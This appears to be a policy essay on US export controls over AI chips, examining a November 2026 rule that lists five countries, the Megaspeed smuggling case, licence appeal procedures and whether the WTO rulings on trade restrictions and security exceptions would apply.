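Organisations that depend on AI should also have two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and a stored open-weight model to fall back on. They should practise switching to it. Small countries can share the cost with their neighbours. The poorest countries should probably start by patching software and securing passwords, because Woodward and Rogoyski think money spent on these almost certainly buys more safety today than money spent on training models.

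The United Kingdom has followed much of this advice. It has a public supercomputer, a government institute that tests AI models, and a consortium building a national open-weight model. British users still lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. Good backups keep a country from being helpless when it loses a leading model, but its defences still get worse, and it still has to negotiate to get the model back.

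Woodward and Rogoyski accept this, and tell governments to seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails. People who think excluded countries are owed reasons ask for much the same things. On this version of the view, a country needs both reasons and independence, and a backup makes it easier to insist on the reasons.

The backup can also depend on US approval. A Thai ministry that wanted 64 advanced Nvidia chips to run a stored copy of Kimi K3 might need a licence from BIS to buy them. BIS would have little reason to refuse such a small order today, so the ministry would do well to apply before it needs the chips.

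## Whether the country lists match the security risk

In November 2026, BIS named five countries, including Thailand, as posing an "unacceptable risk of diversion", meaning it thinks chips sent there are too likely to end up with Chinese users. A Thai ministry that wants 64 chips may therefore need a licence. This reason justifies the list only if the risk is real in all five countries and clearly lower in those BIS left off.

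### Estimates and prosecutions

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that smuggling was eroding the American lead, but gave no figure. Two months later Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the same think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on incomplete evidence, such as the smuggling cases that became public.

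Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about 855,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If each smuggled chip was about as powerful as an H100, the low estimate of 10,000 smuggled chips would be about 1% of that total, and the median estimate of 140,000 would be about a sixth. The low estimate would be a minor problem, while the median would mean the controls have a serious gap. But even an exact count of the chips smuggled into China would not show which countries they went through, so BIS could not use it to justify listing Brazil.

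Prosecutions are more useful for tracing routes. In November 2025, US prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They said 400 A100s, an older model, had reached China, with about as much computing power as 130 H100s. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud in buying servers, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

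Prosecutions are a poor guide to how much chip smuggling happens in each country, because they cover only the people who got caught. Singapore may have more charges than its neighbours because it has more smugglers, or because its police look harder. If BIS counted prosecutions against a country, it would penalise governments for pursuing smugglers, which is what it wants them to do.

### The Megaspeed case

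Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, was one of Nvidia's biggest chip customers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). The US and Singaporean governments have each published an account of their investigations.

The US Commerce and Justice departments gave their account of the Megaspeed case on 16 November 2026, the day BIS released its rule. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) reports them as saying that Commerce had noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials checked the company's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice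 Department now leads a criminal investigation.

Singapore's home affairs ministry had published its own account four days earlier. The country's police and customs service began investigating in February 2025, without a request from any other country. They suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of making false declarations when buying servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere.

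Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, when BIS came to inspect. The police interviewed Huang that day and impounded her passport. By February 2026 they had decided they had too little evidence that she had committed any offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, let her leave, and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

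The two accounts mostly agree on dates, but they give different impressions of how well the governments worked together. The Americans describe the June visit as a joint check, while the Singaporeans describe it as a BIS inspection on the same day as a police interview for their own case. In both accounts, Commerce had been investigating since the previous year when it told Singapore, the government best placed to help. Singapore asked US authorities for help getting information about Supermicro, an American company that supplied servers, in July 2025 and several more times from September, and says it has received little.

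Nobody has yet proved in court that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and the company says its business is lawful. On 23 November BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited only a "significant risk" that the companies were involved in diversion or would be, and did not say that any diversion had occurred.

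BIS restricted all of Singapore a week before it moved to blacklist Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the scandal. Megaspeed was still not on the blacklist on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), 17 months after Nvidia had decided to stop selling to it. Blacklisting it sooner would have harmed honest Singaporean buyers very little. Officials may have delayed to avoid alerting the company, but they had already alerted it by inspecting its premises.

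A better argument for acting against a whole country is that a smuggler can register a new company faster than BIS can blacklist the old one. The blacklist entries for Megaspeed's Singaporean and Thai companies both list "7Road International" as another name. A countrywide licence requirement applies to a new company from its first order.

### The evidence for each of the five

| Country | Companies blacklisted in November 2026 | Other public evidence |
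|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Three | Servers in the Singapore investigation went there, the Florida charges describe it as a route, and many of its data centres serve Chinese companies |
| Singapore | Three | Megaspeed is based there, and Singapore has charged four people and four companies |
| Thailand | One | The Florida charges describe it as a route, and Chinese companies use its data centres |
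| Indonesia | None | Officials raided Megaspeed's local office at the FBI's request |
| Brazil | None | The Chinese owner of TikTok plans a very large data centre there |

The evidence is strongest for Malaysia and Singapore, weaker for Thailand, and weakest for Indonesia. However, one company that BIS listed under Malaysia is called PT Megaspeed International, and "PT" is the usual Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company.

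Brazil is the exception. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, wants to build a 300-megawatt data centre at Pecém, its largest outside China. Folha de S.Paulo's *Data center da ByteDance no Brasil enfrenta restrição dos EUA* (2026) reported that banks had hoped to complete a US$1.2 billion loan for the project in November but were reassessing it because of the new controls. At 130 to 180 megawatts per 100,000 chips, the site could run roughly 170,000 to 230,000 chips if all its power went to them.

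That would be a lot of computing power for a Chinese company, and American officials could reasonably worry about it. But it isn't smuggling, because ByteDance planned the site openly, at a time when BIS's published advice was that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS has published no evidence that anyone smuggles chips through Brazil.

BIS's new data-centre control already applies in every country, but its exception for recommender systems may explain why BIS also needed to list Brazil to deal with Pecém. ByteDance could argue that the site would mainly choose videos for TikTok users, and so would need no licence under the data-centre control. The separate licence requirement for Brazil has no such exception in BIS's summary, so BIS could still review the chips. Machado da Costa (2026), in *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok*, likewise reported that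 the exception does not guarantee the project its chips.

If this is right, BIS made every Brazilian university apply for a licence so that it could keep control over one building, when it could have narrowed the recommender exception instead. BIS has also used "diversion" for two different problems, smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres. Malaysia has both, and the Chinese use there is heavy. Brazil seems to have only the prospect of the second, which more customs staff would not address.

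The timing of Singapore's listing also suggests that a change in risk was not the only reason for it. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules, minister tells Semafor* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeatedly delayed listing Singapore and acted only when critics turned on his department. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the department was scrambling to look tough after press stories that it had ignored smuggling. Singapore may have belonged on the list all along, even if officials acted under pressure. If so, the delay was a security failure, and clear criteria for listing a country would have made it harder to keep postponing the decision.

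### Countries BIS left off

Some obvious candidates, such as the UAE and Vietnam, are not among the five because buyers there already needed licences. Both are in country groups that BIS has covered since October 2023. The five should be compared with countries whose buyers still need no licence for ordinary purchases.

Japan is one of them. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Chinese company Tencent had arranged, through an intermediary, to use much of a data centre in Osaka that held about 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. This arrangement was apparently legal and quite similar to what ByteDance planned in Brazil, except that the Osaka site was already running.

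In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from trade records, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia. Each server of that model holds eight AI chips, so the shipments would have included nearly 9,000, over 20 times as many as the Florida defendants allegedly got to China. Like China, Russia is under a US arms embargo, and BIS did not limit its stated concern to diversion to China.

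BIS may have good reasons for treating these countries differently. Japan might share information about its data centres' customers, for example, or India might have stopped the trade with Russia. Officials could state either reason in a sentence without endangering anyone. Until they do, a Brazilian can reasonably suspect that Washington treats Japan and India more favourably because it values them more as partners.

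Some American analysts also want limits on certain countries for reasons unrelated to smuggling. CNAS recommended keeping something like the diffusion rule's caps for the UAE and Saudi Arabia because those countries might be able to overtake the United States in AI. Better policing of smuggling in the UAE would not address that concern. If BIS restricted a country for this reason but cited diversion, the country would waste its effort on preventing diversion.

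Gaps in the list also make it less effective, because smugglers can move. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of a related problem, whether to withhold powerful AI models from the public. Restriction delays only people who have no other way to get something equivalent. In the simplest version, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of having one after t years is:

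1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. Restriction gives attackers an advantage in access whenever their rate is higher.

The rates would be different for chips, but the same thing could happen. A smuggler who can no longer use Singapore can set up a company in a country that isn't on the list, while a university in Bangkok has to stay in Thailand. Commey adds that the model doesn't show that restriction is a mistake, since even a short delay to attackers may be very valuable. Smuggled servers also have to be shipped, so moving to a new country is harder for a smuggler than switching to a different AI model would be.

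### What the American exemption suggests

If the risk came mainly from weak customs checks, exempting American-owned buyers would make little sense, because someone could divert servers from an American-owned warehouse in Johor too. The exemption makes more sense if BIS thinks the risk depends on who owns the chips.

The best defence of the exemption is that American owners are easier to punish. A US court can order the parent company to hand over its records, and prosecutors can charge its executives. The required reports give BIS a list of where the chips should be. BIS's summary of the data-centre control includes no exception for American companies, so one that wanted to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor to ByteDance for training models would still need a licence. None of the cases above involves chips that disappeared from a data centre run by a large American cloud company.

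An American address is a weak safeguard by itself, though. The Florida defendants allegedly used a company in Tampa as a front. A reporting requirement may catch careless smugglers, but a determined one could form an American parent company and file false reports. The defence works for Microsoft because the company has a business to lose.

A Japanese or Malaysian operator with a long record, regular inspections and assets in the United States would offer much of the same security. BIS could approve such companies individually, as it would have done under the diffusion rule. According to Lucas, the Brazilian software companies' association complained that the exemption would create inequality between Brazilian and American firms. To answer that complaint on security grounds, BIS would have to explain why an honest Brazilian company can't qualify by accepting the same reporting and the jurisdiction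 of American courts.

### Selling the H200 to China

The five-country list is hard to reconcile with BIS's decision in January 2026 to review sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. BIS limited that change to chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 (about 15,800) but not the B200 (about 36,000). Buyers must also have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use.

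BIS will also review applications for the five countries case by case. A university in Bangkok ordering 100 H200s and an internet company in Beijing ordering 10,000 would now face the same default, although Thailand is not under an arms embargo.

The two policies are reasonably consistent for the newest chips. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses to export B200s to China, so it has reason to watch B200s going to Malaysia. It is less clear why BIS should worry much about H200s reaching China through Thailand when it is willing to consider licensing direct sales of H200s to China.

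BIS has a reason to treat smuggled chips differently from licensed ones. In a licensed sale, it knows the buyer, can refuse one with military links, and can count the chips towards its limit on total sales, whereas a smuggler sells to whomever he chooses. But the harm from one smuggled H200 must be smaller than it was when BIS was trying to keep the whole class of chip out of China. BIS could therefore let small buyers in the five countries have H200-class chips without a licence, as the diffusion rule would have done, while still requiring one for newer chips and large orders.

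### What secrecy protects

Officials might worry that published criteria would teach smugglers what to avoid, but that risk depends on what the criteria cover. For example, BIS could say that it expects governments to inspect large data centres every year and answer its questions within 30 days. A smuggler couldn't do much with this, because he can't change how Malaysia runs its inspections. He might look for a country with fewer inspections, but he probably already knows which ports are lax.

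BIS has good reason to keep some warning signs about companies secret. If it revealed that it gives extra scrutiny to firms less than a year old that pay through Hong Kong, smugglers would buy older firms and pay through somewhere else. Yet it published the 12 million TPP threshold for data centres, so operators know exactly how much they can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. It presumably decided that honest operators needed to know the limit, even though dishonest ones would use it too. Similarly, governments trying to get off the list need to know what standard they must meet.

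Protecting intelligence sources is a more serious concern. If only three people knew about a shipment and BIS described it, the smugglers could work out who had talked. But much of the evidence probably comes from sales records, customs data and inspections, whose existence is no secret. In the Megaspeed case, the two departments disclosed when the investigation had begun, when they had asked for Nvidia's records and whom they had interviewed, while a criminal investigation was still open. Disclosure carried less risk by then, because the press had been covering the story widely for a week.

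CNAS warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to a rush of stockpiling and smuggling. That is a reason to keep a rule secret until it takes effect, but not afterwards.

### Four ways to disclose more

BIS has several choices between publishing its files and saying almost nothing.

| Method | What it reveals | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | What BIS looks for when it judges a country | Everyone, including smugglers |
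| A summary of grounds | Which criteria a country failed, and what kind of evidence BIS has | Everyone, including smugglers |
| Confidential disclosure | Suspected companies, shipments and dates | A few officials in the country concerned |
| Review by a cleared outsider | Whether the evidence supports the listing | The outsider sees the evidence, and others learn only the conclusion |

Published criteria would reveal the least about any particular case. Malaysia could use them to compare itself with Japan, and Brazil could learn whether a Chinese-backed data centre is enough to get a country listed. But a government could meet the criteria only on paper. BIS could reduce this problem by including results, such as the share of inspected servers found where they should be.

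A summary of grounds would add a few sentences on each country. For Malaysia, it might say that inspectors could not find a certain number of servers and that Chinese companies used a large share of data-centre capacity. The summary would give no names, though people might guess them in a country with very few suspects. Any mention of a large Chinese project in Brazil would identify Pecém, but that would do little harm because the project is public.

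Confidential disclosure would help most with catching smugglers, and Singapore and the United States already have a way to do it. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that they discussed Megaspeed at a senior level in Washington on 12 and 13 November. *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (The Star, 2026) reports that they are setting up a mechanism to help enforce the American controls. If that mechanism had existed in 2024, the two investigations might not have run separately for months. No one can know whether American evidence would have changed the decision on Huang, but the Singaporean police could at least have considered it before she left.

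A foreign official given confidential information could warn a suspect, and the United States will trust some governments much less than Singapore's. It could start by sharing information about older shipments, or about companies it has already blacklisted, and share more if nothing leaks. Confidential disclosure also would not help a Thai university or a Brazilian software company, which would still have only BIS's one-line reason.

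An outside reviewer would suit cases in which BIS trusts neither the public nor the other government with its evidence. A retired American judge with a security clearance could read the whole file on Indonesia, question the officials, and report whether the evidence supported their conclusion. Indonesia would not learn which companies BIS suspected, so the review would not help it catch them. Indonesia might also doubt a reviewer chosen by Washington, though Washington could let it pick from a list of cleared candidates.

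Such a review would also make up for how few people BIS has to consult before listing a country. According to Bot Mutiny, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decided to blacklist Megaspeed and the six other companies. But the Commerce Secretary has to consult only one colleague to add a whole country to the November 2026 list.

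## What reasons and appeals the law gives now

Under US law, a company that BIS refuses a licence gets written reasons and an appeal, but the government of a country that BIS puts on its list gets neither. That government could take the United States to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where two old rulings on similar lists would help its case. But the US government denies that the WTO may judge its security measures, and it can stop any ruling against it from taking effect.

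Suppose a Malaysian-owned data-centre company in Johor orders 500 B200 chips in January 2027, to rent to banks and universities in Southeast Asia. It has no Chinese customers, so BIS's data-centre control doesn't apply. The order still needs a licence, because Malaysia is on the five-country list and the company isn't American-owned.

### Applying for the licence

The Johor company may not be able to apply for an export licence itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, only a person in the United States may apply to export goods from there. If the servers come from California, either the supplier has to apply or the company has to authorise an American agent to do it. If the chips come straight from Taiwan, US law treats the shipment as a re-export, and the company can probably apply in its own name.

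BIS sends its reasons for refusing a license to the applicant. If the applicant is a supplier with a long waiting list, it may not bother to contest the refusal of one order in Johor.

Before applying, a company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether BIS is likely to license a particular deal. BIS has 30 days to answer, though its answer isn't binding. According to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister still had questions about the licences in November 2026, and an advisory opinion could answer some of them. But BIS limits these opinions to what its regulations mean, so Malaysia couldn't use one to find out why BIS had listed it.

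The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refer an application to the Defense, State and Energy departments, under the procedure in its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. A department that recommends refusal has to give its reasons and cite a legal basis. If a department sends no reasoned recommendation within 30 days, BIS assumes that it doesn't object. If the departments disagree, an interagency committee takes up the case, and the applicant may be able to present its side in person at an open session. A department that dislikes the outcome, but not the applicant, can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board chaired by the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President.

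BIS must settle each licence application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days. Several kinds of delay don't count towards the limit, including time spent waiting for assurances from a foreign government about how a buyer will use the goods. The Secretary of State asks for those assurances if BIS would otherwise refuse the licence. BIS may also want to check the buyer before deciding, and if the host government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account.

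The Malaysian government can therefore help or harm the company's application, but it has no right to take part in the decision, and BIS doesn't have to tell it the result.

### The letter of refusal

If BIS intends to refuse, it has to write to the applicant within five days of deciding. The letter must include:

- the legal basis for the refusal
- the specific considerations behind it, as far as national security and foreign policy allow
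- any changes to the application that would lead BIS to reconsider
- the name of an official who can discuss the case
- how to appeal

This could be very useful to the Johor company. BIS might write that it distrusts one of the company's customers but would reconsider if the company dropped that customer and accepted inspections. But no regulation requires BIS to tell the Malaysian government what would change its mind about Malaysia.

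The exception for national security and foreign policy is the obvious weakness. Nearly every refusal in Malaysia will be over the risk of chips reaching China, so officials could often use the exception to justify withholding details. The applicant might learn little more than which regulation BIS applied.

The applicant has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the date of the letter, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. If BIS decided on day 90 and took the full five days to write the letter, the refusal would become final on day 140, and the appeal deadline would be day 185.

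Under BIS's licensing rules, the time to appeal runs from the final refusal, but under its appeal rules it runs from the date on the written notice. A refusal can become final without further notice, so under the appeal rules the time to appeal could run out on the day the refusal becomes final. The licensing rules probably prevail because they are more specific, but appealing early would be safer.

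### An appeal to the head of the agency

According to the *Appeals and Judicial Review* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action may appeal to the Under Secretary, currently Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. That seems to include the Johor company, even if its supplier made the application.

The company has to explain precisely why the refusal harms it and why Kessler should change it. It can ask for an informal hearing, normally in Washington, but he can say no. The refusal stays in force while he decides, unless he agrees to suspend it. He must decide within a "reasonable time", which the rules don't define. His decision is final, and he must give it in writing with reasons.

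An appeal like this might well correct a simple mistake, which Kessler would have no reason to defend. It is less likely to succeed if BIS refused the licence because of a policy he supports. He can also hand the appeal to another BIS official, so nobody outside the agency has to review the case.

### Why Malaysia can't appeal its listing

Malaysia cannot use this procedure to get off the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the five countries by amending a section of the export regulations, and its rules do not allow appeals against issuing or amending regulations. The Johor company cannot appeal either, however much harm the listing does.

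The export regulations define a "person" broadly enough to include a government, so a Malaysian ministry could appeal if BIS refused a licence for the ministry's own chips. It could argue that officials had misjudged its application, but it could not ask Kessler to decide that Malaysia should never have needed a licence.

Under BIS's appeal rules, anyone may ask the agency to change a regulation "at any time". Malaysia, for example, could ask BIS to take it off the list. But the rules set no deadline for BIS to reply and don't require it to reply at all.

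A country added later might have a better argument if the Commerce Secretary added it by order instead of by amending the regulation. The country could then argue that the order was an administrative action, open to appeal. BIS could easily prevent this by amending the regulation each time.

Companies on BIS's trade blacklist are in a similar position to Malaysia. Megaspeed can ask BIS to take it off the list, but it can't appeal to the Under Secretary if BIS refuses.

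### Going to court

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most US agencies to publish a proposed rule, consider comments on it and explain the final version. It also lets a court strike the rule down if it is arbitrary. Congress exempted most export control decisions from these provisions in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the exemption appears in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024). BIS therefore didn't have to consult anyone before listing Malaysia, and Malaysia can't sue on the ordinary ground that the listing is arbitrary.

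An earlier export control law contained a similar exemption, but it also said that Congress wanted the public to have a meaningful chance to comment, where practicable, before new controls took effect (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*). The 2018 exemption has no clause on public participation.

Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after BIS blacklisted it in 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the listing. The judges accepted that a company could still argue that officials had exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but only if the violation was very clear. Malaysia would have trouble meeting that standard, because Congress gave the executive broad power to control exports for national security.

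A constitutional claim might force BIS to disclose more. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same court ruled that Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, should have been shown the unclassified evidence behind an order to give up its wind farms and given a chance to respond. But Ralls already owned the wind farms, which were in Oregon, while the Johor company has no property in the United States and is asking for a licence it has never had. American courts generally don't give foreigners abroad constitutional rights, so the Johor company would probably lose.

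Even if a court took the case, the company might not see the evidence. BIS's rules allow the government to show classified material to the judge in private.

Under the 2018 law, BIS can fine someone for breaking the rules only after giving notice and offering a formal hearing. A suspected smuggler facing a fine therefore has stronger procedural rights than an honest company that can't get a licence. This makes some sense, since a fine takes money that the accused already has, but losing access to chips could easily cost a data centre more than a fine.

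The exemption also does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone, including a Malaysian journalist, can ask BIS for its records on the listing. BIS would probably release little, because it can withhold classified material and normally keeps information about licence applications confidential.

Congress requires the President to notify the Senate's banking committee and the House's foreign affairs committee before the export regulations change, and to explain the intent and rationale. If officials followed the law, both committees received a rationale for the November 2026 rule before it took effect. Malaysia's embassy could ask committee members what they learned, though the members wouldn't have to answer.

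### Comments on the two rules

The Johor company and the Malaysian government can comment on the November 2026 rule until 19 January 2027, under docket BIS-2026-0628. The company could object to the exemption for its American-owned competitors. If it ever wants Chinese customers, it could also comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster called key issues for industry. The government could present evidence on its customs checks and ask BIS to remove Malaysia from the list.

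BIS has invited these comments voluntarily, so it has no general duty to answer them. It sometimes does, as it did with the objections to its first chip controls. US procedure is unlikely to produce anything closer to a reasoned decision on the listing than a reply to Malaysia's comment.

It is unclear whether any foreign government formally commented on the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had 67 comments on its docket, BIS-2025-0001, by mid-May 2025, but the tally doesn't identify who sent them. Even if each comment came from a different government, more than 50 of the roughly 120 capped countries would not have commented.

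Some governments certainly wanted the US to consider their views. *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reported in February that the European Commission was collecting written comments and trying to coordinate a single response. Poland's deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski, told a parliamentary committee that the new administration would review feedback from Poland, other countries and companies until 15 May, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). He may have meant comments on the docket, letters between ministries, or both.

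DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies in Europe, also prepared a response, dated 9 May, objecting that the rule treated EU members inconsistently. BIS announced four days later that it would drop the rule, so the response is very unlikely to have influenced the decision.

Most known efforts by governments have been diplomacy and lobbying. On 15 January 2025, two days after BIS issued the diffusion rule, the American ambassador met a Polish deputy foreign minister. The United States promised further consultations at technical and political levels, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025). Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reported that the Swiss government hired the American law firm Akin Gump to help it get full access to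 AI chips.

Malaysia has similar options. Bernama, the national news agency, reported that the trade ministry saw a 2022 agreement with Washington on semiconductor supply chains as a formal way to discuss limits on AI chips. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has also complained to Trump in person. His complaint may have more effect than a comment on a docket, but no law specifies who must answer it or when.

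### The shrimp ruling

Malaysia has faced a similar US restriction before. A 1989 US law banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that kill sea turtles, unless the State Department had certified the exporting country. Malaysia, Thailand, India and Pakistan complained to the WTO. Its Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the panels that first judge a dispute, ruled on the case, *US–Shrimp*, in 1998.

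The Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict trade to protect turtles, but objected to how American officials had chosen which countries to certify. The officials had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others, and had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the complainants only about four months. The Appellate Body also called the certification process "singularly informal and casual". Its criticisms of the procedure closely fit the five-country list.

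| What the Appellate Body found missing in 1998 | Malaysia's position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A formal chance to be heard before the decision | Comments only after the rule took effect |
| A written decision with reasons | One general reason for all five countries |
| Direct notice to the countries refused | Its minister was still seeking the official requirements two days after BIS released the rule |
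| A way to appeal or get a review | None against the listing |

Unfortunately for Malaysia, much of the ruling may not apply to chips. The United States defended its shrimp ban under Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Article XX permits restrictions for purposes such as conservation, but its opening words forbid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. The United States would defend its chip controls under Article XXI, which covers security and doesn't contain those words.

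The Appellate Body also relied on Article X, which covers restrictions on exports as well as imports and requires governments to administer their trade rules in a "uniform, impartial and reasonable manner". Article X would help Malaysia most if BIS handled the Johor company's application badly. It is weaker against the list of five countries, because the list is part of the rule's content and the Appellate Body had held in earlier cases that this requirement applies only to how officials administer a rule.

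Another complication is that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. GATT clearly covers a government's restrictions on exports from its own territory, but less clearly covers US restrictions on a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia. Malaysia would do better to bring a case about servers shipped from California.

After the ruling, the United States kept the ban but changed its procedure. Under guidelines revised in 1999, the State Department would warn a government that it was likely to be refused, explain why, and let it respond before the final decision. Malaysia complained again because its shrimp were still barred, but lost in 2001.

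A fair procedure therefore didn't guarantee Malaysia access to the American market. But the revised guidelines weaken the objection that Washington couldn't manage a hearing for every country on a list, because the State Department committed itself to holding such hearings every year for shrimp imports.

### The closed list of twelve countries

The other ruling, *EC–Tariff Preferences* (2004), is about a list that countries couldn't join. The European Communities, the EU's predecessor at the WTO, charged lower tariffs on some goods from 12 countries that were fighting the drug trade, 11 in Latin America plus Pakistan. India, which competed with Pakistan in some of those goods, complained.

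The Appellate Body rejected India's argument that rich countries must give all developing countries the same preferences. It held that the Europeans could treat developing countries differently if they were responding to real differences in need, but had to offer the same treatment to every country with the same need.

The list of 12 failed this test. The European regulation had no criteria for adding another country with a serious drug problem or for removing a country whose problem had gone away. The only way to add a country was to amend the regulation.

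The diffusion rule's partner list had the same faults and, judging by BIS's summary, so does the five-country list. BIS may have had a good reason for treating Malaysia differently from Japan, but neither Malaysia nor anyone else can check whether BIS would treat another country that posed the same risk the same way.

This ruling has even less direct force over export controls than the shrimp ruling does, because the Appellate Body was interpreting the word "non-discriminatory" in a 1979 decision on tariff preferences for developing countries, and a chip licence isn't a tariff preference. Malaysia could cite the ruling as an example of how to judge a list fairly, but couldn't base its case on the ruling.

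GATT's Article XI generally prohibits restrictions on exports other than taxes and duties, and Articles I and XIII require a government to treat all WTO members alike. Requiring a licence to export chips to Malaysia but not to Japan seems to conflict with those rules, however good the criteria for choosing between countries are. The United States would probably need an exception to justify any such list of countries.

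In 2005 the Europeans replaced their list with a scheme whose main conditions they published, including ratifying a set of treaties on human rights, labour, the environment and drugs. Like the Americans in the shrimp case, they kept the power to favour some countries, but other countries could now see what they had to do to qualify.

### The security exception

Article XXI(b) lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. Two of these might cover chips: trade in goods carried on "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment, and a time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

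The dispute is about how much the words "which it considers" cover. The United States argues that they apply to the whole clause, including the circumstances, so a WTO panel can only note that a government has invoked the exception. The United States has held roughly this position since at least 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export licensing and it replied that the controls were for security. The other GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

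No panel ruled on the question until 2019. In *Russia–Traffic in Transit*, Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory. The panel decided that it could review the case in steps:

1. The panel decides for itself whether one of the listed circumstances exists.
2. The government says what its essential security interests are, and it must do so in good faith. It can't simply relabel a commercial interest.
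3. The measure must have a plausible connection to those interests.
4. If it does, the government decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia won easily because of its conflict with Ukraine. Later panels have been less accommodating. In 2020, in a dispute with Qatar, a panel accepted most of Saudi Arabia's defence, which relied on an identically worded exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. But the panel found no plausible connection between Saudi security and the country's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

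In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States in several cases. Some concerned its tariffs on steel and aluminium, which it had justified on security grounds, and another concerned its requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as made in China. The panels decided that neither situation was grave enough to count as an emergency in international relations.

If Malaysia challenged the licence requirement, the United States would have a better argument from military supply than from an emergency. The Hong Kong case suggests that tension between Washington and Beijing isn't an emergency on its own. Chips resold from Johor, however, could reach the Chinese armed forces. The word "indirectly" in the military supply clause supports this argument, though panels have said little about that part of the clause. The evidence of smuggling through Malaysia makes the connection between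 the licence requirement and American security seem plausible enough.

Malaysia would do best to challenge the parts that look commercial, such as the exemption for American-owned companies and the willingness to sell H200s to China for a share of the revenue. The United States can defend both on security grounds, so Malaysia could easily lose even if the panel followed the 2019 approach. Brazil would have a stronger case, because BIS has published no evidence of smuggling there.

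A country that brings a case might at least get some reasons. Under the 2019 approach, the other government has to explain its security interests well enough for a panel to test its good faith, although Article XXI(a) lets it withhold any information it considers sensitive. GATT's members also decided in 1982 that governments using Article XXI should keep the others informed "to the fullest extent possible". Nobody enforces that decision, but it is about as close as trade law comes to requiring an explanation for a security measure.

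### China's complaint and the missing appeals body

In December 2022, two months after the first chip controls, China asked the United States for WTO consultations, the compulsory first stage of a dispute. It argued, among other things, that the controls broke the rules against export restrictions and discrimination. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. China could have asked for a panel after 60 days, but more than two years later it still hadn't asked for one.

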